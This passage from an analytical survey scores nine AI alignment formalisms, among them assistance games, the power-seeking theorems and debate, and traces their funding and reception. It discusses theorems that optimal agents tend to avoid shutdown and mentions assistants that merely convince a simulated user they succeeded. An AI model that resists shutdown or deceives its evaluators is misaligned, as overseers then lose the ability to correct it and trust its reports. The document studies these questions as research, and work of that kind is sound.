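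This is good evidence that large assistance games can be worth solving, but weaker evidence that they beat current methods. After pretraining on simulated building, the imitation baseline learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help. The researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, which is hard to apply when most of the assistant's actions are steps to the left or right that nobody could rate in isolation. The game also has no off switch, so the experiment doesn't test the best-known prediction about assistance games.

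*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) reports that most games still cannot be solved exactly, but it identifies a class that a robot can solve exactly because one human action is enough to reveal the goal.

Their example involves two block structures. From the current position, one requires a block at the side, and the other requires a block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot gives the first structure a probability of 20 percent. The person wants that structure and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is working alone raises the probability to only 33 percent, because someone building the other structure would place the side block first half the time. It then builds the wrong structure, and no move by the person could have prevented this.

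A robot that expects the person to communicate understands the move at the side, because it reasons that someone who wanted the other structure would have made the unambiguous move of placing a block on top. Critics had worried that such robots depend too much on people trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that this kind of robot responds more to what people do even when they aren't trying to communicate. That is a reasonable advantage over an overconfident robot, although the evidence so far is a simple simulation.

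### Assistants built on language models

Laidlaw's team also sketched how to replace RLHF with an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden parameter. One language model would play the user, and another would see the description and judge whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant that only convinced the simulated user it had succeeded would still get a low reward, and asking a clarifying question could increase its reward later in the conversation.

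In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. They attribute this to the original definition, which fixes the person's goal in advance and draws it from a known set. Someone planning a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients" and add "no dairy" only after being asked a question. Their version replaces the fixed goal $\theta$ with a changing set of goals in ordinary language. Exact inference is impossible, so a language model proposes goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest.

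In simulated shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of this method matched or beat agents that kept only the conversation or a summary of it. In a smaller test where the correct goal was guaranteed to be among 20 candidates, comparing candidates in pairs found it every time, while simpler prompts succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, every method succeeded only about a third of the time. Thinking of the right goal seems harder than choosing among candidates, and the theory of assistance games offers little help with thinking of it.

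Some current training resembles the recipe from *AssistanceZero*. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains assistants in conversation with simulated users, for example to ask clarifying questions. But simulated users are an obvious substitute for expensive human ones, so the resemblance is weak evidence that this work derives from *AssistanceZero*.

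Anca Dragan, one of the inventors of assistance games, has also worked on an alternative that doesn't infer a reward. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to increase a person's ability to bring about whatever changes they want. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78 percent of the time, and it made 38 percent fewer suggestions.

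### Assistance games and the five tests

Assistance games pass the test of whether other researchers have used them to reach new results. Carey's counterexample and the theorem about signalling both build on the original definitions. But most of the larger advances come from the Berkeley researchers who invented the games and from their collaborators, including those now at Princeton and MIT.

Assistance games fail the test of use by developers, who chose RLHF instead. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied RLHF to an existing language model using rankings from labelers, whereas an assistance game needs a model of how people behave and a way to plan under uncertainty.

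The experiments are encouraging but few. AssistanceZero worked with real people, but PPO failed in the same project, contrary to the hope that standard algorithms would be enough. None of the experiments tested whether a trained assistant would accept being switched off.

The mathematics of assistance games has lasted. The papers from 2025 and 2026 still define a shared reward with a parameter that only the human sees, and Ma and colleagues explicitly change that parameter.

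Hadfield-Menell's team provided a formal definition of the value alignment problem that other researchers use. The hope that it would lead to safer general-purpose assistants remains unfulfilled.

### Counting the goals that favor survival

An agent in the off-switch game can learn from being switched off that its plan was bad. The power-seeking theorems concern agents with a fixed reward, for which shutdown is just another outcome. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked how many such rewards make avoiding shutdown optimal. Unlike a causal influence diagram, which shows the incentives that one objective creates, these theorems concern how many objectives create the same incentive.

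Consider an agent at a fork. Going left leads to shutdown, which is permanent. Going right leads to a room from which the agent can reach a library or a garden and stay there forever. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and the three end states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

| Shutdown | Library | Garden | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
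| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is optimal in four of the six cases because of a symmetry. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the library makes the library best, so the agent should go right. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the garden instead gives a different reward function that also makes going right optimal. So for any three distinct rewards, going right is optimal in twice as many cases as shutdown.

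The general theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the larger set as the smaller. Because a shutdown state leads nowhere else, such agents tend to avoid it when they can reach other outcomes. Turner's team apply this to Pac-Man, where running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open.

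They also define the power of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

$V^*_R$ is the best achievable total reward, and subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in the state. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

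### What the count leaves out

The theorems assume an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and always acts optimally. Their conclusions also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. If the agent at the fork cared only about its next reward, the shutdown state and the room would be equally likely to offer the higher reward.

"Most reward functions" means most rearrangements of a reward function, each counted equally. Developers don't pick a rearrangement at random. Someone who rewards a cleaning robot for tidy rooms would never consider the versions that reward it for standing in a particular corner, but those versions count just as much. Turner and his coauthors acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't favor harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but supporting it requires an argument about the rewards people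 choose, and counting rearrangements doesn't provide one.

Power in this sense is also much narrower than the word suggests. An agent that keeps the library and the garden open takes nothing from anyone. The 2019 paper only conjectures that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and it says there is not yet a formal understanding of when seeking power disempowers other agents.

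The largest gap is that the theorems describe the best policies for a reward function without showing that training finds them. A trained network is whatever the training process produces, and many different networks can earn the same reward in training and then act differently elsewhere.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the argument requires only a decision procedure with a setting that can redirect it, not optimality. Let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in set $A$ when its setting is $\theta$. A setting favors $A$ over $B$ if $f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta)$. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if some rearrangement turns every setting that favors $A$ into one that favors $B$. If there are $n$ such rearrangements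 and they never produce the same setting twice, at least $n$ times as many settings favor $B$ as favor $A$.

Suppose a procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. It is retargetable because changing the 1 to any of the other five numbers makes it avoid the ghost, so it survives for five of the six numbers. A quantilizer that starts from a uniform distribution is also retargetable in the Pac-Man example, because swapping two outcomes' utilities swaps their chances of being chosen. A procedure that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable.

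The condition is so general that even a procedure that picks at random among the ghost, a cherry and an apple meets it. That procedure avoids the ghost two times in three, though it has no goals. "Tending to seek power" can therefore mean only tending to land in the larger of two sets of outcomes, and the theorem alone doesn't distinguish an agent that would resist shutdown from one that chooses at random.

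In real training, the setting would be the reward function and the procedure would be the whole training process. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method has to produce agents for many tasks. They illustrate this with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but say it is speculative to extend the argument to real-world agents that take power from people.

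### The author's reassessment

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the forum post that introduced the original results. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to how it describes what reward does, and expected that description to harm the intuitions of readers who don't already know better.

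The 2022 paper explains the mistake in a footnote. Reward determines how the network's weights change during training, but it doesn't follow that the trained network has reward as its goal or will pursue it in new situations. Counting reward functions is therefore the wrong approach, because what matters is which goals, if any, the network has after training. In his note, Turner says that the 2022 paper treats reward functions more realistically, so the criticism doesn't apply equally to both papers.

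Philosophers have used the theorems as evidence in a larger argument. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists both papers among recent attempts to formalize the idea that AI agents will probably seek power, and examines what they imply about existential risk. He is skeptical, as the title suggests. This use of the theorems is sensible because they state precisely what a critic has to dispute. It also shows a danger, which is that a proof about optimal policies can seem to support a prediction about trained systems when it doesn't.

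### The power-seeking theorems and the five tests

The power-seeking theorems barely pass the test of new results by others, if they pass it at all. Turner and Tadepalli, who wrote the sequel, also co-wrote the original. Thorstad also lists two papers by other people, but only one, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in 2023, came after the original theorems. The other, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, dates from 2015.

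Developers have no direct use for the power-seeking theorems. A company that wants to know whether its model resists shutdown can test the model, and the results wouldn't depend on what share of rearranged reward functions favor survival.

Experiments have neither confirmed nor corrected the power-seeking theorems; the main correction came from thinking harder about what training does. One could train many agents on rearranged rewards and count how many avoid shutdown, but even if the count matched the theorems' prediction, we would learn little about systems trained on rewards that people chose.

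The mathematics carried over to the sequel, which still counts rearrangements and includes the older definition of "most" as a special case. But the sequel drops the assumption that policies are optimal, on which the original theorems rest.

Turner's team wanted to clarify a debate between researchers who expected intelligent agents to seek power and others who thought this expectation attributed human instincts to machines. They succeeded for optimal agents, whose tendency to keep options open follows from the structure of the environment and does not require human-like instincts. They also expected later work to extend the theory to learned policies in the real world, which has happened only partly.

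## What the formalisms that held up have in common

The first table gives each formalism's results on the five tests, best first. A "yes" is worth 1 point, a "partly" half a point, and a "no" or "unclear" nothing.

| Formalism | New results by others | Use by developers | Experiments | Mathematics persists | Stated aim met | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3.5 |
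| Laws of reward overoptimization | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Partly | 3 |
| Assistance games | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | 3 |
| Causal influence diagrams | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | 2.5 |
| Logical induction | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2.5 |
| Quantilizers | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | 2 |
| Power-seeking theorems | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | 1.5 |
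| Tiling agents | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | 1 |
| Taxonomy of Goodhart's law | No | No | No | No | Partly | 0.5 |

None of the nine formalisms clearly passes the test of use by developers, so any claim that one held up has to rest on the other four tests. A cutoff of 2.5 points puts five formalisms above the line and four below. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since only half a point separates quantilizers from causal influence diagrams. The program games that grew out of the tiling work would also reach 2.5 points if counted separately.

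The second table lists the traits that might explain the scores.

| Formalism | Kind | Contact with experiments | Breadth of aim | Distance from real training | Did a failed test change the definitions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Design (of a game) | Yes | Broad | Medium | Yes |
| Laws of reward overoptimization | Descriptive | Yes | Narrow | Short | No |
| Assistance games | Design | Yes | Broad | Medium | In one variant |
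| Causal influence diagrams | Descriptive | Yes | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Logical induction | Design (of a reasoner) | No | Medium | Long | No |
| Quantilizers | Design | Yes | Medium | Medium | No |
| Power-seeking theorems | Descriptive | No | Narrow | Long | Yes, after criticism |
| Tiling agents | Design | No | Broad | Long | No, later work replaced them |
| Taxonomy of Goodhart's law | Descriptive | No | Narrow | Medium | No |

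### Descriptive tools against agent designs

Descriptive tools such as the overoptimization laws and causal diagrams seem to last longer than agent designs such as tiling agents. This is plausible because people can test a descriptive tool without first building a particular agent.

The full set of cases doesn't support that conclusion. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, advises case-study researchers to compare conditional probabilities. Here, that means comparing the share of formalisms with a trait that held up to the share without it that did. Two of the four descriptive tools held up, as did three of the five designs. Excluding debate, which specifies a game rather than an agent, two of the four remaining designs held up, the same share as for descriptive tools.

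The power-seeking theorems are the clearest example of a descriptive tool that didn't last, partly because their conclusion depends on how somebody draws the environment. Thorstad illustrates this with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. In the previous section's fork, going right was best for two-thirds of the rearrangements, because it led to two end states and going left led only to shutdown. If we replace the shutdown state with a Dreamland of four states, in any of which the agent can stay, four of the six possible end states are on the left, so going left is best for two-thirds of the rearrangements.

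The states in Dreamland could all be harmless, such as different ways of counting sheep. A capable agent might see that they are nearly the same and value them alike, in which case counting states doesn't tell us much about shutdown either. Or most agents might go to Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless. Thorstad thinks either possibility undermines the argument from the theorems to catastrophe.

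*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more abstract model of decisions and reaches a milder verdict. It finds some truth in the idea that power helps with many goals, but concludes that one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. The idea has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. For ordinary agents, the need to know something about their goals seriously limits its use as a descriptive tool, because developers are often trying to find out what those goals are.

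The two descriptive tools that held up take inputs available from a real system. Researchers can measure KL divergence, and developers know at least some of the arrows in a causal diagram. Nobody can supply an optimal policy for the real world, and the taxonomy gives no procedure for classifying a failure. This might be the distinction that matters, but there are only four cases, and a trait assigned at random to two of them would match the two that held up one time in six.

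### Ambition

Any advantage from modest aims is too small to see in these nine formalisms, even though the fifth test, whether a formalism did what its founders said it would, favors them. Two of the three formalisms with broad aims held up (debate and assistance games, but not tiling agents), as did three of the other six. Debate has one of the most ambitious aims and the highest score. The taxonomy, which only set out to clarify some mechanisms, came last.

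Being able to partly succeed may help a formalism more. Complexity theory lets debate researchers state exactly which questions a judge can settle under given assumptions, so even a weaker protocol is a result that others can improve on. But work on tiling agents also produced a partial result, showing that an agent could approve a fixed number of successors, each weaker than the last, and few people found a use for it.

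People can also use a modest theorem to support a much stronger claim, so the breadth of a founding paper's aim is a poor guide to how its theorems will later be used. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open, but Thorstad points out that the argument for existential risk also needs AI agents to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He draws a comparison with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it even if he could get away with it.

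### Closeness to real training

Four of the six formalisms at a short or medium distance from real training held up, compared with one of the three at a long distance. Most of this difference depends on classifying assistance games as medium. The table does so because their definition uses the ordinary vocabulary of reinforcement learning, but they also need components that ordinary training of language models lacks. Moving them to "long" changes the counts to three of five and two of four.

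Assistance games also suggest that sharing a vocabulary with engineers isn't enough for adoption, and quantilizers suggest the same about being easy to approximate. These cases can't settle whether closeness leads to adoption, since none of the nine clearly passed the test of use by developers.

### Experiments and the defense of idealized models

Of the proposed traits, contact with experiments best distinguishes the formalisms that held up from those that faded. Four of the five formalisms with this trait held up, compared with one of the four without it. The exceptions are quantilizers, which faded despite Carey's three experiments, and logical induction, which held up without any.

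Philosophers of science have given reasons why a formalism might be valuable without such contact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes *exploratory models*, which serve as starting points rather than accounts of particular systems. An early example is the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, which don't accurately describe any actual population but gave ecologists something to refine. Tiling agents could be defended in the same way, though the defense is weaker because the later work on trust mostly replaced the original mathematics instead of refining it.

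Some philosophers go further, arguing that certain idealizations are permanent and that scientists needn't check them. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, disagree, but they also reject the demand that a model be compared with a complete description of reality, which nobody has. They think it is enough to relax one assumption at a time and see what happens. Their main example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored relativity although the electron moves fast enough for relativity to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld's relativistic version predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's missed, and it reduced to Bohr's model at low speeds. That gave physicists some reason to trust Bohr's model within limits, even though both versions treated the proton as having no internal structure.

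Luo and Chua quote a principle from the philosopher John Earman that an effect isn't genuine if it vanishes along with the idealization. This standard is useful for alignment formalisms because even a very idealized one can meet it. The 2018 debate theorem did not, because most of the gain disappeared once the debaters had limited computing power, though later protocols recovered part of it. The conclusion of the power-seeking theorems survived when Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality, but in a form so general that a procedure choosing at random also satisfies it.

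Another test, which the *Models in Science* article attributes to the philosopher Ronald Laymon, is whether real systems behave more like an ideal system as they get closer to it. We can apply conclusions about the ideal system to real ones only if they do. Sometimes they don't, and the ideal system at the limit behaves differently from every system that approaches it. Nobody has shown that trained agents come to resemble the optimal policy for their training reward as they become more capable. The difficulty for logical induction is that nobody can tell how close a reasoner is to the limit.

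Biologists also reason about optimal behavior, for example when they explain a trait by assuming that natural selection has perfected it. According to one defense described in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, such a model can explain a trait if it gets the role of selection right and distorts only factors that make little difference, such as random drift. This defense doesn't cover using the power-seeking theorems to predict trained systems, because the theorems leave out the training process, which makes a large difference.

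### Correctability

A formalism is *correctable* if there is a definite way for a counterexample or experiment to force a change in it. Causal influence diagrams and debate are good examples, because researchers revised both in response to criticism.

The trait is hard to apply consistently, however. If a formalism qualifies when a counterexample *could* force a revision, every formalism with a theorem qualifies, including tiling agents, and only the taxonomy is doubtful. If a revision must have happened, four formalisms qualify, and three of them held up, compared with two of the five that don't qualify. This stricter version excludes the overoptimization laws, whose formulas stayed the same after experiments found their limits, and includes the power-seeking theorems, which Turner and Tadepalli revised without attracting many new users.

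A history of revisions may also be a result of success rather than a cause of it, because people find flaws in the formalisms they use and repair the ones they want to keep using. On the other hand, the fourth test is biased against revised formalisms, because it favors mathematics that stays the same.

### Hindsight, circularity and small numbers

People still remember all nine formalisms, and that alone could create a false pattern. Geddes (1990) gives an example from political science in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Many scholars had concluded that repressing labor helps poor countries grow, because governments did so in fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil. Repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, but only 7 percent in a much wider sample of developing countries, where the more repressive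 countries grew slightly more slowly. Geddes didn't claim to have refuted the theory, since other factors could be hiding a real effect, but she showed that studying mainly the successes had made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

It helps that the nine cases include some failures, but they leave out formalisms that vanished completely. Suppose there were 20 of those. If 10 had been in contact with experiments, the share that held up would be 4 of 15 with contact and 1 of 14 without, so contact would still look helpful. If 18 had been, the shares would be 4 of 23 and 1 of 6, about 17 percent each, and the apparent advantage would disappear. A split of 18 to 2 is lopsided, but nobody has compiled the list of vanished formalisms that would rule it out.

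There is also some circularity. "Held up" partly means "people have tried it on real models", so formalisms that are close to training and in contact with experiments score higher by definition. Ignoring the third test removes some of this effect. The same five formalisms still score highest, but logical induction rises from last among them to a tie for first with debate and assistance games. The association with experiments therefore doesn't come only from the scoring, although the ranking within the top five partly does.

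Other definitions of success would change which formalisms count as having held up, as well as their ranking. If holding up required clear use by developers, none of the nine would qualify, and there would be no successes to explain. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, observe that disputes over selection bias can get stuck on how to define the outcome and which cases to compare.

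Looking for one trait that all the successes share and all the failures lack is an unreliable way to explain why some formalisms held up. Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists what this method has to assume when there are few cases: the cause always produces the effect, nobody has measured anything wrongly, there is only one cause, and causes don't interact. All four assumptions are doubtful here. The traits also tend to occur together. The overoptimization laws are descriptive, narrow, tested and close to training, while tiling agents are the opposite on all four counts, so we can't tell which trait made the difference by comparing them.

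Chance is a problem even without these complications. There are 126 ways to choose five formalisms out of nine, so a random trait present in five of them would match the five successes perfectly 1 time in 126. That sounds like strong protection against coincidence. But somebody who tries twelve independent traits of this kind has a probability of

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{125}{126}\right)^{12} \approx 0.09$$

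of finding at least one perfect match, and it isn't hard to think of twelve traits.

None of the traits above perfectly separates the formalisms that held up from those that faded. Contact with experiments is present in five cases, four of them successes. A trait assigned to five cases at random would include at least four successes in 21 of the 126 possible arrangements, or one time in six. With twelve independent random traits, the chance that at least one would match this well is 89 percent. Real traits overlap, which reduces the effective number of traits, but choices such as how to classify assistance games increase it again.

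### The comparisons that survive

A simple count is enough to reject the claims that descriptive tools outlast designs and that modest aims outlast ambitious ones. The evidence for closeness to training changes with a single debatable entry. Contact with experiments remains a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak because the pattern would occur by chance one time in six.

Comparisons between closely related formalisms are more informative because they share more background. Tiling agents and program games both rely on Löb's theorem, and several of the same people worked on both at about the same time, but program games held up much better. Given two programs and a proof system, whether the programs cooperate has a definite answer, and an outsider can prove it, as Duclaux and colleagues did for problems an earlier paper had left open. It was harder to divide the question of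 whether an agent's trust in its successor is justified into problems of that size.

The taxonomy of Goodhart's law and the overoptimization laws are also useful to compare, since both describe what happens when people optimize a proxy. Researchers could fit the overoptimization curves to new data and see where they failed. The taxonomy gave them little to fit, although Gao's group found its categories' names helpful when discussing the curves. This pair is less well matched, because the overoptimization paper came from a large company with the models and computing power to run the experiments.

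The histories of debate and of causal influence diagrams support the same conclusion. In both, somebody found a specific failure, and later work adopted the repaired definitions. We know in these cases that the criticism came before the change, so we don't have to infer it from a table.

In all of these comparisons, the version that lasted gave outsiders definite questions they could settle. However, the first test partly selects for this property, and such pairs are easy to notice in hindsight. The property is also not enough on its own. Anyone can check the three-line proof of a quantilizer's guarantee, and Carey showed precisely where the guarantee fails, yet few people went on to use quantilizers.

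## Whether sponsorship and timing explain the outcomes as well

A formalism may instead last for reasons that have little to do with its mathematics. A rich laboratory may pay its founders to keep working on it, or systems to try it on may already exist when it appears. The table lists the points from the previous section alongside each formalism's date and its founders' main employer at the time.

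| Formalism | First appeared | Founders' main employer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 2018 | OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Laws of reward overoptimization | 2022 | OpenAI | 3 |
| Assistance games | 2016 | UC Berkeley | 3 |
| Causal influence diagrams | 2019 | DeepMind | 2.5 |
| Logical induction | 2016 | MIRI | 2.5 |
| Quantilizers | 2016 | MIRI | 2 |
| Power-seeking theorems | 2019 | Universities | 1.5 |
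| Tiling agents | 2013 | MIRI | 1 |
| Taxonomy of Goodhart's law | 2018 | MIRI (one of two authors) | 0.5 |

All three formalisms from companies held up, compared with two of the other six. If employers made no difference, the chance of all three holding up would be about one in eight. This is slightly stronger evidence than there is for contact with experiments, where the corresponding chance is one in six. But every formalism from a company also had contact with experiments, so no case separates the effect of company support from that of experiments.

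Dates alone explain little about which formalisms held up. Two of the four from 2016 or earlier did, as did three of the five later ones. The highest and lowest scores both went to formalisms from 2018.

### What MIRI's funders thought of its work

MIRI's finances are unusually well documented because its largest funder published its doubts. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own, a question close to the tiling work. The reviewers were eight academics and four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei).

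With one exception, the advisers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore recommended $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

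Of the advisers, Christiano tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. That is a reason to doubt that he and Amodei, another adviser, simply preferred a different approach, though both later co-wrote the 2018 debate paper.

The money came soon afterwards anyway. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years, made mainly because a well-regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Most of the advisers' opinions were still unfavorable. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years. According to MIRI (2024), its annual spending rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to a peak of $7.7 million in 2020.

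Money doesn't seem to have been enough. Despite this growth, the advisers' forecast has so far come true: deep learning has produced today's leading systems, and their developers don't use the formalisms MIRI was studying.

### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It turned to alignment around 2003 and made mathematical research its main work in 2013. In 2017 it began a program that aimed to replace gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, with a more transparent foundation.

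In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. He worried that insights about alignment might also speed up AI capabilities. Researchers had also reported thinking more freely when they didn't expect to publish, and writing for outsiders took time. He expected MIRI to lose collaborators, feedback and some donations because of the policy.

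According to the same post, Soares had found a solution to the original tiling problem, and a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". The paper doesn't seem to have appeared. Other researchers couldn't build on a result they hadn't seen, so the institution's choices probably did hold this formalism back. But those choices can't have started the decline, because the run of posts on tiling had stopped in 2015. All four of MIRI's formalisms in the table were also public before the policy began.

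MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the 2017 program had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, so this is probably the clearest case of a well-funded formal program that failed. The program isn't among the nine because MIRI never published the technical details.

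MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020. After changing direction in 2023, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development.

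MIRI staff disputed some people's conclusion that the institute had given up on technical work. They said that the 2020 announcement concerned only the 2017 program and that research on the foundations of agency had continued throughout, but conceded that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer saw a technical agenda promising enough to work on themselves. The staff's account fits the record better, but a young researcher choosing a topic in 2024 might not have cared about the difference, since the institute that had promoted this research no longer put it first.

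### Did MIRI's pessimism put others off?

A reader of the 2024 announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in dissuading people from technical research. A mathematician whom MIRI had once funded argued more broadly that when MIRI seemed to declare defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed, and that its extreme pessimism discouraged those who might have continued.

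This is plausible for the years after 2020, but it comes too late to explain the earlier outcomes. Work on tiling had stalled five years before, and there were only a few papers on quantilizers. Nobody seems to have counted the researchers who considered this kind of work and decided against it, or asked them why.

The mathematician also criticized MIRI for neglecting existing research in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. That criticism may explain more of the difference in outcomes. Debate used the standard definitions of complexity theory from the start, so thousands of people already had the training to work on it, whereas anyone who wanted to contribute to tiling first had to learn a problem that few people outside MIRI recognized.

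### Different outcomes with the same sponsor

MIRI employed at least one founder of each of four formalisms, and those four scored from 0.5 to 2.5. All nine scored from 0.5 to 3.5, so most of the variation remains among formalisms with the same sponsor. Two of the four, quantilizers and logical induction, also appeared in the same year. Sponsorship therefore can't be the whole explanation, although MIRI may have given some of these projects more time and attention than others.

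Scott Garrabrant led the paper on logical induction and co-wrote the Goodhart taxonomy two years later, so the two share a researcher and an employer. He had considerable standing at MIRI when the taxonomy appeared, since in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) MIRI gave him the job of forecasting its progress. Yet logical induction scored 2.5 points and the taxonomy 0.5, probably because logical induction had theorems that other people could use, while the taxonomy had mostly names. The logical induction paper also had more authors, five compared with the taxonomy's two.

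Ramana Kumar worked on both the tiling research, which faded, and the causal diagrams, which held up. He co-wrote the paper on self-referential reasoning that Open Philanthropy's reviewer singled out as technically impressive. MIRI later described him as a research associate based at DeepMind, and he is an author of several papers listed by the Causal Incentives Working Group. His case suggests that a lack of ability wasn't why the tiling work faded. But the sponsor and the formalism changed together, so his case can't show whether DeepMind's support or the diagrams themselves made the difference.

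### How debate outlasted the wait for capable models

Debate counts against the simplest version of the timing explanation. In 2018 no language model could argue well enough to test debate, and Google DeepMind's training runs did not come until eight years later.

Steady sponsorship helped sustain debate through this period. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving describes leading teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind before he moved to what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. A 2024 TIME profile, *Geoffrey Irving*, reports his view that companies can't easily put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they want to.

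UK AISI's alignment team used debate as the worked example in its 2025 research agenda. The team planned to divide the case for debate's safety into separate problems, then find and fund specialists who didn't yet work on alignment. It thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as the field had.

That summer the institute launched a grant fund, the Alignment Project, with over £15 million. Irving reported that it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, about 100 of them very promising, and was £13–17 million short of what it needed to support the promising ones. By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money went to about 60 projects in eight countries. UK AISI's *The Alignment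 Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund covers alignment in general, and it is unclear how much went to debate.

Grants like these can directly improve how a formalism does on the first test, because they pay outsiders to derive new results. How a sponsor spends its money may matter as much as the amount. In 2020 MIRI spent $7.7 million in-house and kept most of its work private, so outsiders had little to build on.

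Work on assistance games also continued, mainly at universities, through the nine years between the original paper and the Minecraft experiment. Language models made quantilizers easy to approximate within a few years of Taylor's paper, but few people took up her design. A formalism seems able to last without suitable systems at the start, and having them later doesn't seem to be enough for people to adopt it.

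### When sponsors choose what already looks useful

Companies may also support formalisms because they look usable. Support would then be partly a result of the traits it is supposed to replace as an explanation. The best-documented example is the 2017 grant to MIRI, which came after the work on logical induction was done and an outsider had praised it. The overoptimization laws similarly grew out of a training method that OpenAI was already using, so the company had a practical reason to want them.

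UK AISI's reasons for focusing on honesty, which debate is meant to reward, also suggest that usefulness came before sponsorship. Its alignment team thinks that honesty is relatively easy to define precisely and that people can sometimes verify it. But Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had co-invented debate seven years earlier and may have brought the idea with him, whatever its merits. A sponsor that adopted a formalism without employing any of its inventors would be better evidence that usefulness came first.

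### What money and timing do explain

Experimental testing, the trait that best matched the outcomes, depends partly on sponsors' money. A university group could have thought of Gao's experiments or DeepMind's debate training but would have struggled to pay for either at that scale. Smaller tests, such as the experiments with quantilizers and assistance games, were still affordable.

Sponsorship also explains why causal influence diagrams have remained in use with so few outside users. The working group published papers every year from 2019 to 2024, and a core of researchers with stable jobs can keep using a set of definitions for that long. Sponsorship therefore helps a formalism pass the test of persistence even if nobody else wants it.

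Timing matters most for the overoptimization laws. Nobody could have measured them in 2013, because the reward models they describe didn't exist. Timing may also have hurt MIRI's early work, because its researchers had to guess what kind of system they were preparing for.

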